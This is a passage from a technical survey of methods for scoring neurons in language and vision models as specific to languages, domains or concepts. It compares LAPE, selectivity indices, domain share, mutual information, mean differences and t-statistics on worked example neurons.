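LAPE needs only an activation frequency for each category, so researchers can use it for categories other than natural languages. Kargaran and colleagues applied it to eleven programming languages and English in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because a 1% cutoff gave the languages very different numbers of neurons, they selected the same number for each, initially about 400.

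In Llama 3.1, removing these neurons mainly harmed the language they were labelled with. As Kargaran and colleagues removed more, the gap between that language and the others widened for most languages, but much less for C# and Java. The model represents code in these two languages very much like equivalent code in the others, so there may be few neurons specific to either. In CodeLlama, whose later training focused mainly on code, English was the only language clearly harmed more than the others by removing its own neurons. Setting more than 12,500 neurons to zero sometimes harmed other languages more than the labelled one.

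In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the same score to models that answer questions about images, using five domains: everyday scenes, medicine, driving, documents and remote sensing. In the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, one of these models, they found 2,120 neurons specific to remote sensing and 423 specific to documents.

Setting a domain's neurons to zero throughout LLaVA-NeXT had mixed effects. Accuracy on remote sensing fell from 42.5% to 38.5%, accuracy on medicine barely changed, and the score for driving rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information. An equally plausible explanation is that the low-entropy neurons respond differently to a domain without being needed for it.

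*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) uses LAPE to identify neurons specific to languages and to parts of speech in ParsBERT, a model built for Persian. Japanese had the most specific neurons in almost every layer, while English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. A Persian model is unlikely to have so many neurons for understanding Japanese, so these neurons may be responding to an unfamiliar script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) examines this possibility more generally (see "Surface tokens and formatting").

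## Selectivity indices and domain shares

Selectivity indices and domain shares use mean activations, so they can identify B as a law neuron, which scores based on activation frequency can't do.

### The selectivity index

Neuroscientists use indices of this kind to describe how much a cell prefers one stimulus to another. For example, *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported*, a study of mouse visual cortex, takes a cell's response to its preferred direction of movement, subtracts its response to the opposite direction, and divides by the sum of the two. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the idea to networks that classify images. Write m₁ for a neuron's highest category mean and m₂ for its mean over the other categories:

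index = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the neuron has the same mean in every category, and 1 when it is active in only one category. A neuron that is never active gives 0/0, which Morcos and colleagues count as 0.

| Neuron | Highest mean | Mean of the others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 (maths) | .05 | .89 |
| B | 2.00 (law) | .40 | .67 |
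| C | .012 (maths) | .0004 | .94 |
| D | 1.00 (maths) | .495 | .34 |

The index depends only on the ratio of m₁ to m₂, which is 18 for A, 5 for B, 30 for C and about 2 for D. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten doesn't change the index, so we can compare neurons with very different activation ranges. But C again ranks highest, because the index doesn't require a minimum level of activity.

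The term "selectivity index" also refers to other formulas. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) bases its index on the number of classes among the 100 images that most activate a neuron. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* divides a difference in mean responses by a standard deviation. A reported selectivity index of .8 is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

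### Neurons that respond to several categories

D has the lowest index of the four, but its activity is useful evidence about a text's subject, because a text that activates D is probably not law. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss neurons with some information about many classes, and they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which does not have this problem.

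Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The simplest version for our example asks how much we learn about a token's category from whether the neuron is active on it. With equal amounts of text in each category, it is

I = h(average of the f(k)) − average of the h(f(k))

where f(k) is the activation frequency in category k and h(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). The second term is the uncertainty about whether the neuron is active when we know the category, and the first is the uncertainty when we don't.

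This gives .19 for A, .14 for D, and about .002 for both B and C. D carries almost three-quarters as much information as A. C had the highest index but carries about 1% as much as A because it is rarely active. B scores low because this version does not use activation strength. A version that used the full activation values could detect B's preference for law.

A neuron that is always active on law and never on maths or code has a mutual information of .64, the maximum for three categories. A neuron that is always active on maths and code and never on law has the same value, because it also separates law from the other two. If both neurons have an activation of 1 whenever they are active, their selectivity indices are 1 and .33. Mutual information can therefore identify informative neurons, but it doesn't show which category a neuron prefers or whether several categories share it.

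The two measures can also disagree about whole networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. Units in the networks with batch normalization were less selective by the index but carried more mutual information about the image's class.

With many categories, the index has the opposite fault and makes shared neurons look specific. A neuron that responds equally to two of K categories and not at all to the others has an index of (K − 2)/K, which is .33 with three categories and .90 with twenty. With 1,000 categories, a neuron that responds only to 50 of them, and equally to each, scores .91.

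Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes. They computed the index for each unit's best and second-best classes. In the last two hidden layers, it averaged about .85 for the best class and .82–.83 for the second-best. One unit scored .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws.

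### Negative means

The index, like entropy computed from means, can be misleading or undefined when means are negative, as they can be in most current models. Suppose a neuron's highest mean is .10. If its other means average −.05, the index is .15/.05, or 3. If they average −.10, the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. If they average −.15, the index is −5, although the neuron clearly responds most to the category with the highest mean.

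Some researchers simply limit the range. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, a neuroscience study, shows any value beyond 1 or −1 as 1 or −1. Others change the formula, and each change has a cost:

- You, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, use the absolute value of each mean. A neuron that averages .5 in one category and −.5 in all the others then scores 0.
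- *Feature contamination* (2024) uses absolute values only in the denominator, and compares the highest mean with the mean over all categories. A neuron for which the first is positive and the second negative always scores almost exactly 1, even if the values are .001 and −.001.
- Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, subtract the minimum activation before computing the index, which makes every value zero or more. The result then depends on one extreme value. If A's lowest activation were −.28, about the lowest SiLU can produce, its index would fall from .89 to .56 with the same category means.

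### What an average leaves out

The index also ignores how a neuron's activations vary within a category. In an invented example from Gale and colleagues, a unit that responds to one image in a class of 100, and to nothing else, scores 1.0, the same as a unit that responds strongly to all 100. In another, every image in one class activates the unit more than any image outside the class, so the classes are perfectly separable. The index is still only .06, because the unit is highly active on everything and the gap is small.

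The index can be similarly misleading for real units. The AlexNet hidden unit with the highest index scored .94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from a single class. Another unit, with an index of .92, looked like a monarch butterfly detector. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, yet 72 of the 1,241 monarch images did not activate it at all.

Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection, such as informedness, which is the share of a category's items with activations above a threshold minus the same share for all other items. With tokens as the items and a threshold of zero, informedness for maths is .60 − .05 = .55 for A and about .006 for C. Informedness therefore ranks A above C without a separate activity floor, but it does require a threshold, which Gale and colleagues choose for each unit to maximise the score.

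### Domain share

Domain share is the score behind the comparison of academic subjects and languages by Armstrong and colleagues. It divides a neuron's mean in one category by the sum of its means:

share(k) = m(k) / [m(1) + … + m(K)]

Armstrong and colleagues discard the sign of each activation, so their means are never negative. They count a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share is above .60.

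The largest shares in our example are .90 for A, .71 for B, .94 for C and .50 for D. The cutoff labels A and C as maths neurons and B as a law neuron. Only one category can have a share above .50, so the rule cannot label D as shared by maths and code. It leaves D unlabelled, as it would a neuron that responds equally to everything.

The largest share also does not reflect how the rest is divided. A neuron with shares of .61, .39 and 0 counts as specific, even though it responds nearly two-thirds as strongly to the second category as to the first.

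Armstrong and colleagues exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest mean activation over all categories, about 460 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They describe these neurons as highly active in every category. Removing them harms performance in all categories, so including them in any set would exaggerate that set's importance.

However, the exclusion depends only on overall activity, so it could also remove a neuron with a strong preference. B prefers law but would be excluded first, because it has the highest overall mean of our four neurons (.93). The rule sets no minimum activity, so it would not exclude C, whose overall activity is low.

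### Three categories or twenty

A neuron with no preference among K categories has a share of 1/K in each, or .33 with three categories and .05 with twenty. A share of .60 is therefore 1.8 times the no-preference share with three categories and twelve times that share with twenty. To reach a share of c, a neuron's highest mean must be c(K − 1)/(1 − c) times the average of its other means. For a cutoff of .60, this is 1.5(K − 1) times.

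| Categories | Share with no preference | Ratio needed for a share of .60 | Share at a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .33 | 3 | .60 |
| 4 | .25 | 4.5 | .50 |
| 20 | .05 | 28.5 | .14 |

Suppose we add 17 categories to our example, and A's mean is .05 in each. A still responds 18 times as strongly to maths as to any other category, and its selectivity index is still .89. But its share for maths falls from .90 to .49, so it is no longer labelled a maths neuron.

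Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by their share minus 1/K when choosing sets to remove. Applying a cutoff to this difference would reduce the problem but not solve it. With three categories, a cutoff of .27 above 1/K is a share of .60 and requires a ratio of 3, but with twenty categories it requires a ratio of about 9. A cutoff on the ratio would mean the same thing for any number of categories, though, like the index, it would still work poorly for neurons shared by a few of many categories.

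Armstrong and colleagues used four categories for both languages and academic subjects, so the number of categories can't explain why they found selective neurons for languages but not for subjects. For subjects, 99% of neurons had a largest share of .388 or less, so their highest mean was at most about 1.9 times the average of the other three.

Biologists have the same problem when labelling genes as tissue-specific. *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* (Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi, 2016) compared nine scores on human data from 27 tissues. One score, TSI, has the same formula as the largest domain share. Another, Tau, is 1 minus the ratio of the average of the other tissues' means to the highest tissue mean. Genes with a Tau of .85–.95, close to its maximum of 1, had a TSI of only .20–.43. The formulas alone imply almost exactly this range. A TSI cutoff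 of .60 would reject all of these genes.

### What random responses would score

A score is easier to interpret if we know what a neuron without any real preference would get. You and colleagues worked this out for networks that estimate the distance of each point in a photograph. They divided distances into 64 ranges, treated each range as a category, and supposed that a unit's mean response to each was a random number between zero and some maximum b. With so many categories, the highest mean is close to b and the others average about b/2:

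(b − b/2) / (b + b/2) = 1/3

Their two main networks averaged .43–.49, so the units were more selective than this baseline. The baseline depends on the number of categories. With three, the expected index is about .36, slightly higher than D's score of .34.

Under the same random model, about 22% of neurons would pass a domain-share threshold of .60 with three categories, 5% with four, and practically none with twenty.

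However, in experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons passed even for languages, far below the 5% this model predicts for four categories. The model draws each category's mean independently, whereas a real neuron's means over thousands of tokens are usually similar across categories. The model is therefore a useful reference point for the scale of the index, but a poor estimate of how many neurons would pass by chance.

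Shuffling the category labels gives a more realistic baseline. *Anterior cingulate cortex provides the neural substrates for feedback-driven iteration of decision*, a neuroscience study, randomly reassigned its trials between two conditions 1,000 times and recomputed each cell's selectivity each time. A cell counted as selective if its real score exceeded 95% of its shuffled scores. A researcher could do the same with a language model's prompts, giving all tokens in a prompt the same label because they are related.

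With a 5% error rate, about 23,000 of Mistral's 458,752 neurons would pass the test by chance, so it would need a stricter standard. Passing would also show only that a preference is real, since even a very small one would pass with enough prompts.

Choosing the highest category after seeing the data adds another bias. Even a neuron with no preference will have some category that comes out highest, so its index will be above zero. The remedy in *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria* is to find the preferred condition using half the trials and compute the index on the other half. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* discards an index if its 95% confidence interval is wider than .66 or if total activity is very low. This activity floor could exclude neurons like C.

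### Early experiments on image networks

Morcos and colleagues introduced the index to test whether selective units matter more to a network. They set units to zero one at a time and measured the damage. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's index and the damage was .095. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed none. The results were similar when mutual information was used instead of the index.

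Removing one unit may do little harm if other units perform the same function. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training by adding the average index to the training objective. Training one network to be less selective lowered its average index from .35 to .22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another network, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried.

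These results show that an image classifier can perform well without highly selective units. They are weaker evidence on whether a unit's label is correct, because a unit could matter greatly to one class while barely affecting average accuracy.

The results also depend on the task. In the distance-estimating networks of You and colleagues, removing the most selective units first reduced accuracy faster than removing the least selective first. When they trained one of these networks so that each unit responded to an assigned range of distances, the units' average selectivity index on test images rose from .43 to .75, and the network's main accuracy measure rose slightly, from .849 to .861.

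## Differences between category means

Negative means can make a selectivity index undefined, but one mean can always be subtracted from another. The contrastive mean difference does this with a neuron's means on the target and comparison prompts:

difference = m(target) − m(comparison)

A positive value means the neuron responds more strongly to the target than to the comparison prompts. How informative this is depends on the comparison prompts, which researchers choose in three main ways.

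One category can be compared with all the others combined. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) use 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, and look for neurons that respond more to each trait's statements than to the rest. But an average over several categories can hide one to which the neuron responds almost as strongly. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) avoids this by comparing only the top two categories. It assigns each neuron to the emotion on which it is most often active and scores it by subtracting the second-highest frequency from the highest. In our example, neuron A would score .55 and neuron D only .04, because D is almost as active on code as on maths.

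A second option is a matched control, which resembles the target in everything except the ability of interest. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, someone moves them while he is out, and the model must choose where he will look first. In one control story, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only Tom's story involves a person's belief.

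Minimal pairs match the two sets of prompts most closely, because the prompts in a pair may differ by a single word. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, and selected the 1% of units that best distinguished the two. When they selected units separately from each half of a phenomenon's pairs, the two sets shared 63–95% of their units. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical. The two sets then shared about 1% of their units, as expected by chance.

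### Size and separability

For our four neurons, the target is the category with the highest mean and the comparison is the average of the other two.

| Neuron | Target | Difference | Spread | Difference divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | maths | .85 | .50 | 1.70 |
| B | law | 1.60 | 4.0 | .40 |
| C | maths | .01 | .09 | .13 |
| D | maths | .51 | 1.0 | .51 |

B has the largest raw difference but ranks third after we divide by the spread. The raw difference measures the size of the response. B's average activation rises by 1.60 on law text, so if A and B have equally long output vectors, B's contribution to the block's output changes more on law text than A's does on maths.

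The standardised difference measures separability, or how well the neuron's values distinguish target text from other text. B's values vary so much from prompt to prompt that a high value is weak evidence that the prompt is about law. If the values in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random target prompt has a higher value than a random comparison prompt 61% of the time when the standardised difference is .40, and 89% of the time when it is 1.70.

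Both versions rank C last without an activity floor. Its raw difference is small because it is hardly ever active, and its standardised difference is small because rare bursts of activity raise the spread more than the mean.

The spread is calculated across all three categories together, so a gap between them increases it. This limits the standardised difference to 2.12 for three categories of equal size. Dividing by the spread within categories instead removes the limit and would raise A's score to about 2.8, but would hardly change the other scores.

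Harada and Hamada measure separability with average precision instead of means. They rank the 60 statements by a neuron's activation and, at each statement about the target trait, calculate what share of the statements up to that point are about that trait. The score is the average of these shares. It is 1 if all the target statements come first and about .20 if the order is random. Like the selectivity index, it doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. However, each trait has only 12 statements and the main model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some neurons will score well by luck.

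Whether a score measures the size of the difference between means or the separability of the categories can matter more than its exact formula, as it did for the overlap measures in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Neurons can also be scored by their estimated effect on the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models, compared neurons selective for English and Chinese and found that which language appeared to have its own neurons, and how clearly, depended on the measure of importance.

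### Significance and the number of prompts

Many researchers rank neurons by a t-statistic, which divides the difference by an estimate of its sampling error. In Welch's version, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, it is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where each group has mean m, spread s and n prompts. If both groups have n prompts and the same spread, t is the standardised difference multiplied by √(n/2). It therefore grows with the number of prompts even if the neuron's behaviour stays the same.

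A fixed significance level admits more neurons as the number of prompts per group grows. Suppose we require significance at the 5% level, which means a t of about 2, and use the standardised differences in the table. With 20 prompts per group, A passes with a t of 5.4, and no other neuron exceeds 1.6. With 100 prompts per group, B and D also pass, and with 500, C does too.

*TopoLM* (2024), which describes a language model with its units arranged in space, uses a fixed significance level. Its "language system" consists of every unit that responds significantly more to 160 sentences than to 160 strings of invented words, after a correction for the number of units tested. The correction limits the share of false positives, but units with real but tiny differences can still pass. Tsvilodub and colleagues also start from the 5% level, but they keep only the top 1% of units if more than 1% pass.

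Ranking neurons by t and keeping a fixed percentage mostly avoids the problem. Doubling the number of prompts multiplies every neuron's t by about 1.4, so the ranking changes only because the estimates become less noisy.

A large t value is poor evidence of a large difference between category means. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) reports both t and d′, a standardised difference, for groups of about 600 units.

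| Units selected for | d′ | t |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.39 | 28.1 |
| Demanding problems, such as arithmetic | .54 | 34.9 |
| Theory of mind | .15 | 25.4 |

The language units have nine times the d′ of the theory-of-mind units but almost the same t. Here t depends on the number of units rather than the number of prompts, but a small difference is still highly significant when hundreds of units share it. *Topoformer* (2025), another model with its units arranged in space, had highly significant selectivity for contrasts such as animate versus inanimate sentences, although its average activity was very similar in the two conditions. The effects were even smaller for minimal pairs.

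Pairing prompts can make small differences easier to detect if the test uses the pairs. If the activations for the two prompts in a pair have a correlation of r, a test on the difference within each pair gives a t-statistic 1/√(1 − r) times as large as a test that treats the groups as unrelated, or about three times as large when r is .9. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a paired test where their stories matched exactly. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used Welch's test, so their scores still included variation between sentences that a paired test could have removed.

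### Localizer contrasts

Several of these studies borrow their method from neuroscience. The position of a brain area varies from person to person, so researchers find it in each volunteer with a localizer, a standard experiment that contrasts two conditions. For language, they compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of invented words. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures how selective each small volume of brain is for language by the raw difference between these two responses.

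In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, all twelve words long, ranked the units by Welch's t, and kept the top 1%. Their units are the entries of the vector that leaves each transformer block, not MLP neurons. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of these units. Tsvilodub and colleagues and Kryvosheieva and colleagues also use block outputs in their main experiments. The scores would work the same way on neurons, but the percentages may not carry over.

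AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues compare the absolute values of activations, as do Kryvosheieva and colleagues. A unit with an activation of 0.5 on every sentence and −0.5 on every string of invented words would therefore have a difference of zero, even though its sign separates the two perfectly.

Sentences differ from strings of invented words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so the contrast alone can't show which of these a unit responds to. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues therefore also tested the selected units on scrambled real words and on sentences with invented words in place of the content words. The units' responses resembled those of human language areas, which respond most to ordinary sentences, less to these two conditions, and least to strings of invented words.

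With several controls, a researcher can also require a unit to respond more to the target than to each control separately. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this by computing t for every pairing of a target set with a control set and keeping the lowest value. In the two groups of stories they tested, 50% and 66% of the units were also selected when they pooled all the controls. The stricter rule was less repeatable. Units chosen with pooled controls still responded differently to target and control stories in at least eight of ten tests on new stories, compared with five to seven for the stricter rule.

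### Wilam's calibrated concept profile

Wilam combines a matched control with a standardised difference, and measures how much the result varies when he draws new prompts. He calls this a calibrated concept profile. It has one number per neuron for each element of Python, such as the `for` loop. He computed it for 188 elements in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 neurons.

A program generates the prompts. It draws variable names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in about 253,000 public Python files, which makes it possible to state exactly what population of prompts a result describes. There are three sets, whose letters have nothing to do with our example neurons:

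- **Set A** has the element in its role. For the `for` loop, these are prompts with real loops.
- **Set B** has the same token outside that role, such as the word "for" in a comment, a string or part of a variable name.
- **Set C** is ordinary Python code, generated without regard to any particular element.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Record each neuron's activation at the first token of the element in set A, and at the matching token in set B.

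2. Standardise each activation. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds of position, by combining four classes of token (such as keywords and identifiers) with the fifth of the prompt in which the token stands. For each neuron and each kind of position, he measures the mean μ and spread σ on set C. An activation x becomes (x − μ)/σ, using the values for its own kind of position.

3. Subtract the neuron's average over set B from its average over set A. A result of 2 means that the neuron responds to the element's role by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the token alone.

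4. Select the 5% of neurons with the largest results, which is 7,373 neurons. Wilam calls these the element's carriers.

Subtracting set B removes the response to the token itself. Sets A and B contain the same kinds of positions, so μ cancels and only σ affects the result.

Wilam generates sets A and B twice, with 720 prompts per set each time, and uses the difference between the two resulting profiles as a unit of noise. The unit is √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. The median similarity was .986, which gives a unit of about .17. He can then express the distance between any two profiles as a multiple of this unit. However, both versions use the same eight basic forms of each element and change only the details around them, so the unit leaves out variation between forms. Wilam therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling the forms.

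Two further checks estimate how large a profile would be by chance. The first shuffles the labels of set A and set B, and the second compares two halves of the same set. Wilam ran both on 31 elements. The real profile was typically 11–13 times the 95th percentile of the chance profiles, and always at least about 6 times.

These checks show that the profile as a whole is real, but they don't show that each of the 7,373 carriers responds to the element. The 5% cutoff would select just as many neurons even if only ten responded to the element. Even in an untrained copy of the model, about 28% of the carriers were the same in both draws, compared with the 5% expected for random sets. In the trained model, the overlap was usually above 80%.

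The choice of σ strongly affects which neurons become carriers. Suppose a neuron responds to set A by .5 more than to set B, and its spread is .2 at keywords but 2.0 over all positions. Its score is 2.5 with the keyword spread and .25 with the overall spread. When Wilam merged his 20 kinds of position into broader ones, the median overlap across elements was the 73–87% mentioned earlier. Depending on how he merged them, the overlap was lower than the agreement between two draws of the prompts for 78 to 167 of the 169 elements in this analysis. Changing the standardisation therefore usually changed the carriers more than drawing new prompts did. The class of token mattered more than the position in the prompt.

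It isn't clear which standardisation is best. Wilam removed the carriers of 16 elements and measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens that the grammar requires. The median rise in loss was .40 more than for random neurons when the standardisation used 20 kinds of position, and .73 more when it used a single spread for all positions. The cruder version did better on this test, but Wilam expected this. The finer version leaves out neurons whose values are large only because of position in the prompt, and removing neurons with large values tends to do more damage.

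Standardised scores are also unreliable for comparing response sizes across stages of training, because σ shrinks (see "Random seeds and training checkpoints"). The mix of prompts matters too (see "How many prompts, and which ones").

### What the comparison leaves out

A difference describes a neuron's response relative to a control and doesn't measure its response to categories outside the comparison. If we compare maths only with law, D's difference is .97 and A's is .85, so D looks like the stronger maths neuron. If we compare maths only with code, D's difference is .04. A researcher who left out code couldn't tell that D responds to it almost as strongly as to maths.

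Even within a comparison, a neuron that responds equally to both sides scores zero, just like one that never responds. B's difference between maths and code is zero, although B is active on at least 85% of tokens in both. A low score could therefore mean either that a neuron is shared or that it is inactive.

Comparing each category with all the others uses every category, but it forces a neuron's differences to add up to zero. D's are .505 for maths, .445 for code and −.950 for law. A neuron can still be selected for two categories, as D might be, but never for all of them. This affects how we should read Harada and Hamada's finding that the neurons for their five personality traits overlapped far less than random sets would. They take it to suggest that many neurons are tied mainly to one trait. But the scoring method accounts for some of the low overlap, because if one trait's statements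 rank at the top for a neuron, another trait's can't.

Controls that closely match the task can also exclude neurons the task needs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It multiplied the difference in each neuron's activation by a gradient that estimates the neuron's effect on the answer. A neuron with the same activation for both sums scores zero, even if the model can't add without it.

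This may help explain a puzzling result from Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They selected one set of units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and another by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic units hurt performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units. Both kinds of story require a model to follow events, so the first contrast may have missed units that the tests depend on. With only ten stories of each kind, noise could also have produced a poor selection.

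One remedy is to test the selected units on categories that the contrast left out. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did this with arithmetic and computer code, and found that their language units responded less to both than to sentences.

A more thorough remedy is to run a separate contrast for each category and compare the resulting sets of units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that two versions of agreement between a noun and its determiner (as in "this book" and "these books") shared 86% of their units, while some other pairs of phenomena shared almost none. No unit ranked in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, but one did for 52 of them.

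Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.1% or less, so tasks in different domains share at least 30 times as many neurons as expected by chance, although Han and colleagues describe the domains as relying on largely distinct neurons.

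## What "shared" means, and how the cutoff moves the boundary

Researchers make at least four different claims when they call a neuron shared:

- The neuron is active in every category.
- It has no detectable preference for any category.
- It meets the selection cutoff for more than one category.
- It does the same job in more than one category.

A neuron can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. B is active on at least 85% of tokens in all three domains, but it responds five times as strongly to law, so it has a preference. D meets a frequency cutoff of .40 for both maths and code but is almost never active on law. A neuron that never activates has no detectable preference, yet it would be odd to call it shared.

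The "general" neurons of Zhang and colleagues are shared in the first sense, because they are often active in all ten languages. Han, Andreas and colleagues use the third sense, calling a neuron shared if it is among the most important for at least two of their four domains, so it may do nothing for the other two.

### No preference, or too little data?

A study can fail to find a preference because the neuron has none or because the researchers used too few prompts. Suppose a neuron's standardised difference between two categories comes out at exactly zero. With n prompts in each category, the 95% confidence interval is about

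0 ± 1.96 × √(2/n)

With 20 prompts per category, the interval runs from −.62 to .62. B's standardised difference was .40 and D's was .51, so this neuron could have a preference as strong as either of theirs.

To show that a neuron has no meaningful preference, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of .20, this takes at least about 190 prompts per category, even if the measured difference is zero. With more than two categories, every pair has to pass. Neuron B shows no difference between maths and code, but it would fail when either is compared with law.

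A difference can be real and still fall within the limit. C's standardised difference is .13, and with 2,000 prompts per category its interval would run from about .07 to .19. C would then have a definite preference, but one too small to matter by this standard. The result depends on the score, however, because C is thirty times as active on maths as on code or law and would easily exceed a limit on the ratio of its means.

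Armstrong and colleagues found that no neuron passed their cutoff for academic subjects, but this doesn't by itself show that neurons respond equally to all subjects. They also found that for 99% of neurons, the highest subject mean was at most about 1.9 times the average of the others. This limit is more useful because readers can judge whether a preference of that size is small.

### Testing whether a function transfers

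None of the scores described so far measures what a neuron does in each category. D might respond to brackets in both maths and code, or to fractions in maths and function names in code. One way to investigate this is to learn something about a set of neurons in one category and check whether it holds in another.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, did this with neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer. Earlier work had identified such neurons, fewer than 0.1% of MLP neurons, using general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi gave five models 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each domain, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from the neurons' activations, scaled by the lengths of their output vectors. A penalty during training gave most neurons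 a weight of zero, and the rest were that domain's "hallucination neurons". They then tested every classifier on every domain.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives .50. The classifiers averaged .783 within their own domain and .563 in other domains, where they kept only about a fifth of their advantage over guessing. The code classifiers were weak even on code, averaging .585.

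Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but their domains differed in task as well as subject. The finance task was to judge whether a phrase was positive or negative, and the code task was to spot security flaws. Any wrong answer counted as a hallucination, so a classifier may have learned the signs of a mistake in one kind of task. The poor transfer between domains is good evidence against one universal set of error-predicting weights, but weaker evidence that the neurons differ because of the subject.

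Comparing the neuron sets directly would be less informative than testing transfer. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained classifiers for the same domain with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.467. If several neurons carry similar information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in training can affect which one it keeps. Two domains could therefore have different sets even if the same larger group of neurons predicted errors in both.

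### The scores side by side

The table below lists the main scores for the four example neurons. A lower LAPE score means a more specific neuron, while for the other measures a higher score does. The last row compares only maths with law, so a negative score means a preference for law.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Order, most specific first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | .51 | 1.10 | .28 | .80 | C, A, D, B |
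| Selectivity index | .89 | .67 | .94 | .34 | C, A, B, D |
| Largest domain share | .90 | .71 | .94 | .50 | C, A, B, D |
| Mutual information | .19 | .002 | .002 | .14 | A, D, then B and C level |
| Difference in means | .85 | 1.60 | .01 | .51 | B, A, D, C |
| Difference divided by spread | 1.70 | .40 | .13 | .51 | A, D, B, C |
| Difference, maths minus law | .85 | −1.60 | .01 | .97 | D, A, C, B |

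Each of the four neurons ranks first on at least one score, so the order of any two depends on the score. A and D have the most consistent order: A ranks above D on every score that uses all three domains, and D ranks above A only when we leave out code.

For a fixed number of categories, the selectivity index and the largest domain share always rank neurons in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio between the highest mean and the average of the others. Agreement between the two scores is therefore not independent evidence for the ranking.

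An activity floor would remove much of the disagreement. Without C, neuron A comes first on five of the seven scores. The main remaining disagreement is over the order of B and D. B ranks higher on the index, the domain share and the raw difference, while D ranks higher on LAPE, mutual information and the standardised difference. B is more specific if we care about the size of a neuron's contribution, but D is more useful if we want to use the neuron to identify what kind of text the model is reading.

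The rules described so far can label D as maths, maths and code, law, all three domains, or none, and the choice of cutoff adds further variation.

### Overlap at different cutoffs

Han, Andreas and colleagues tested four selection cutoffs on their 46 tasks, ranking neurons by a method called attribution patching. It is a shortcut for activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, and measures how much the answer changes. Testing every neuron this way would take over a million runs per pair of prompts in the models they studied. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

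attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × ∂L/∂z

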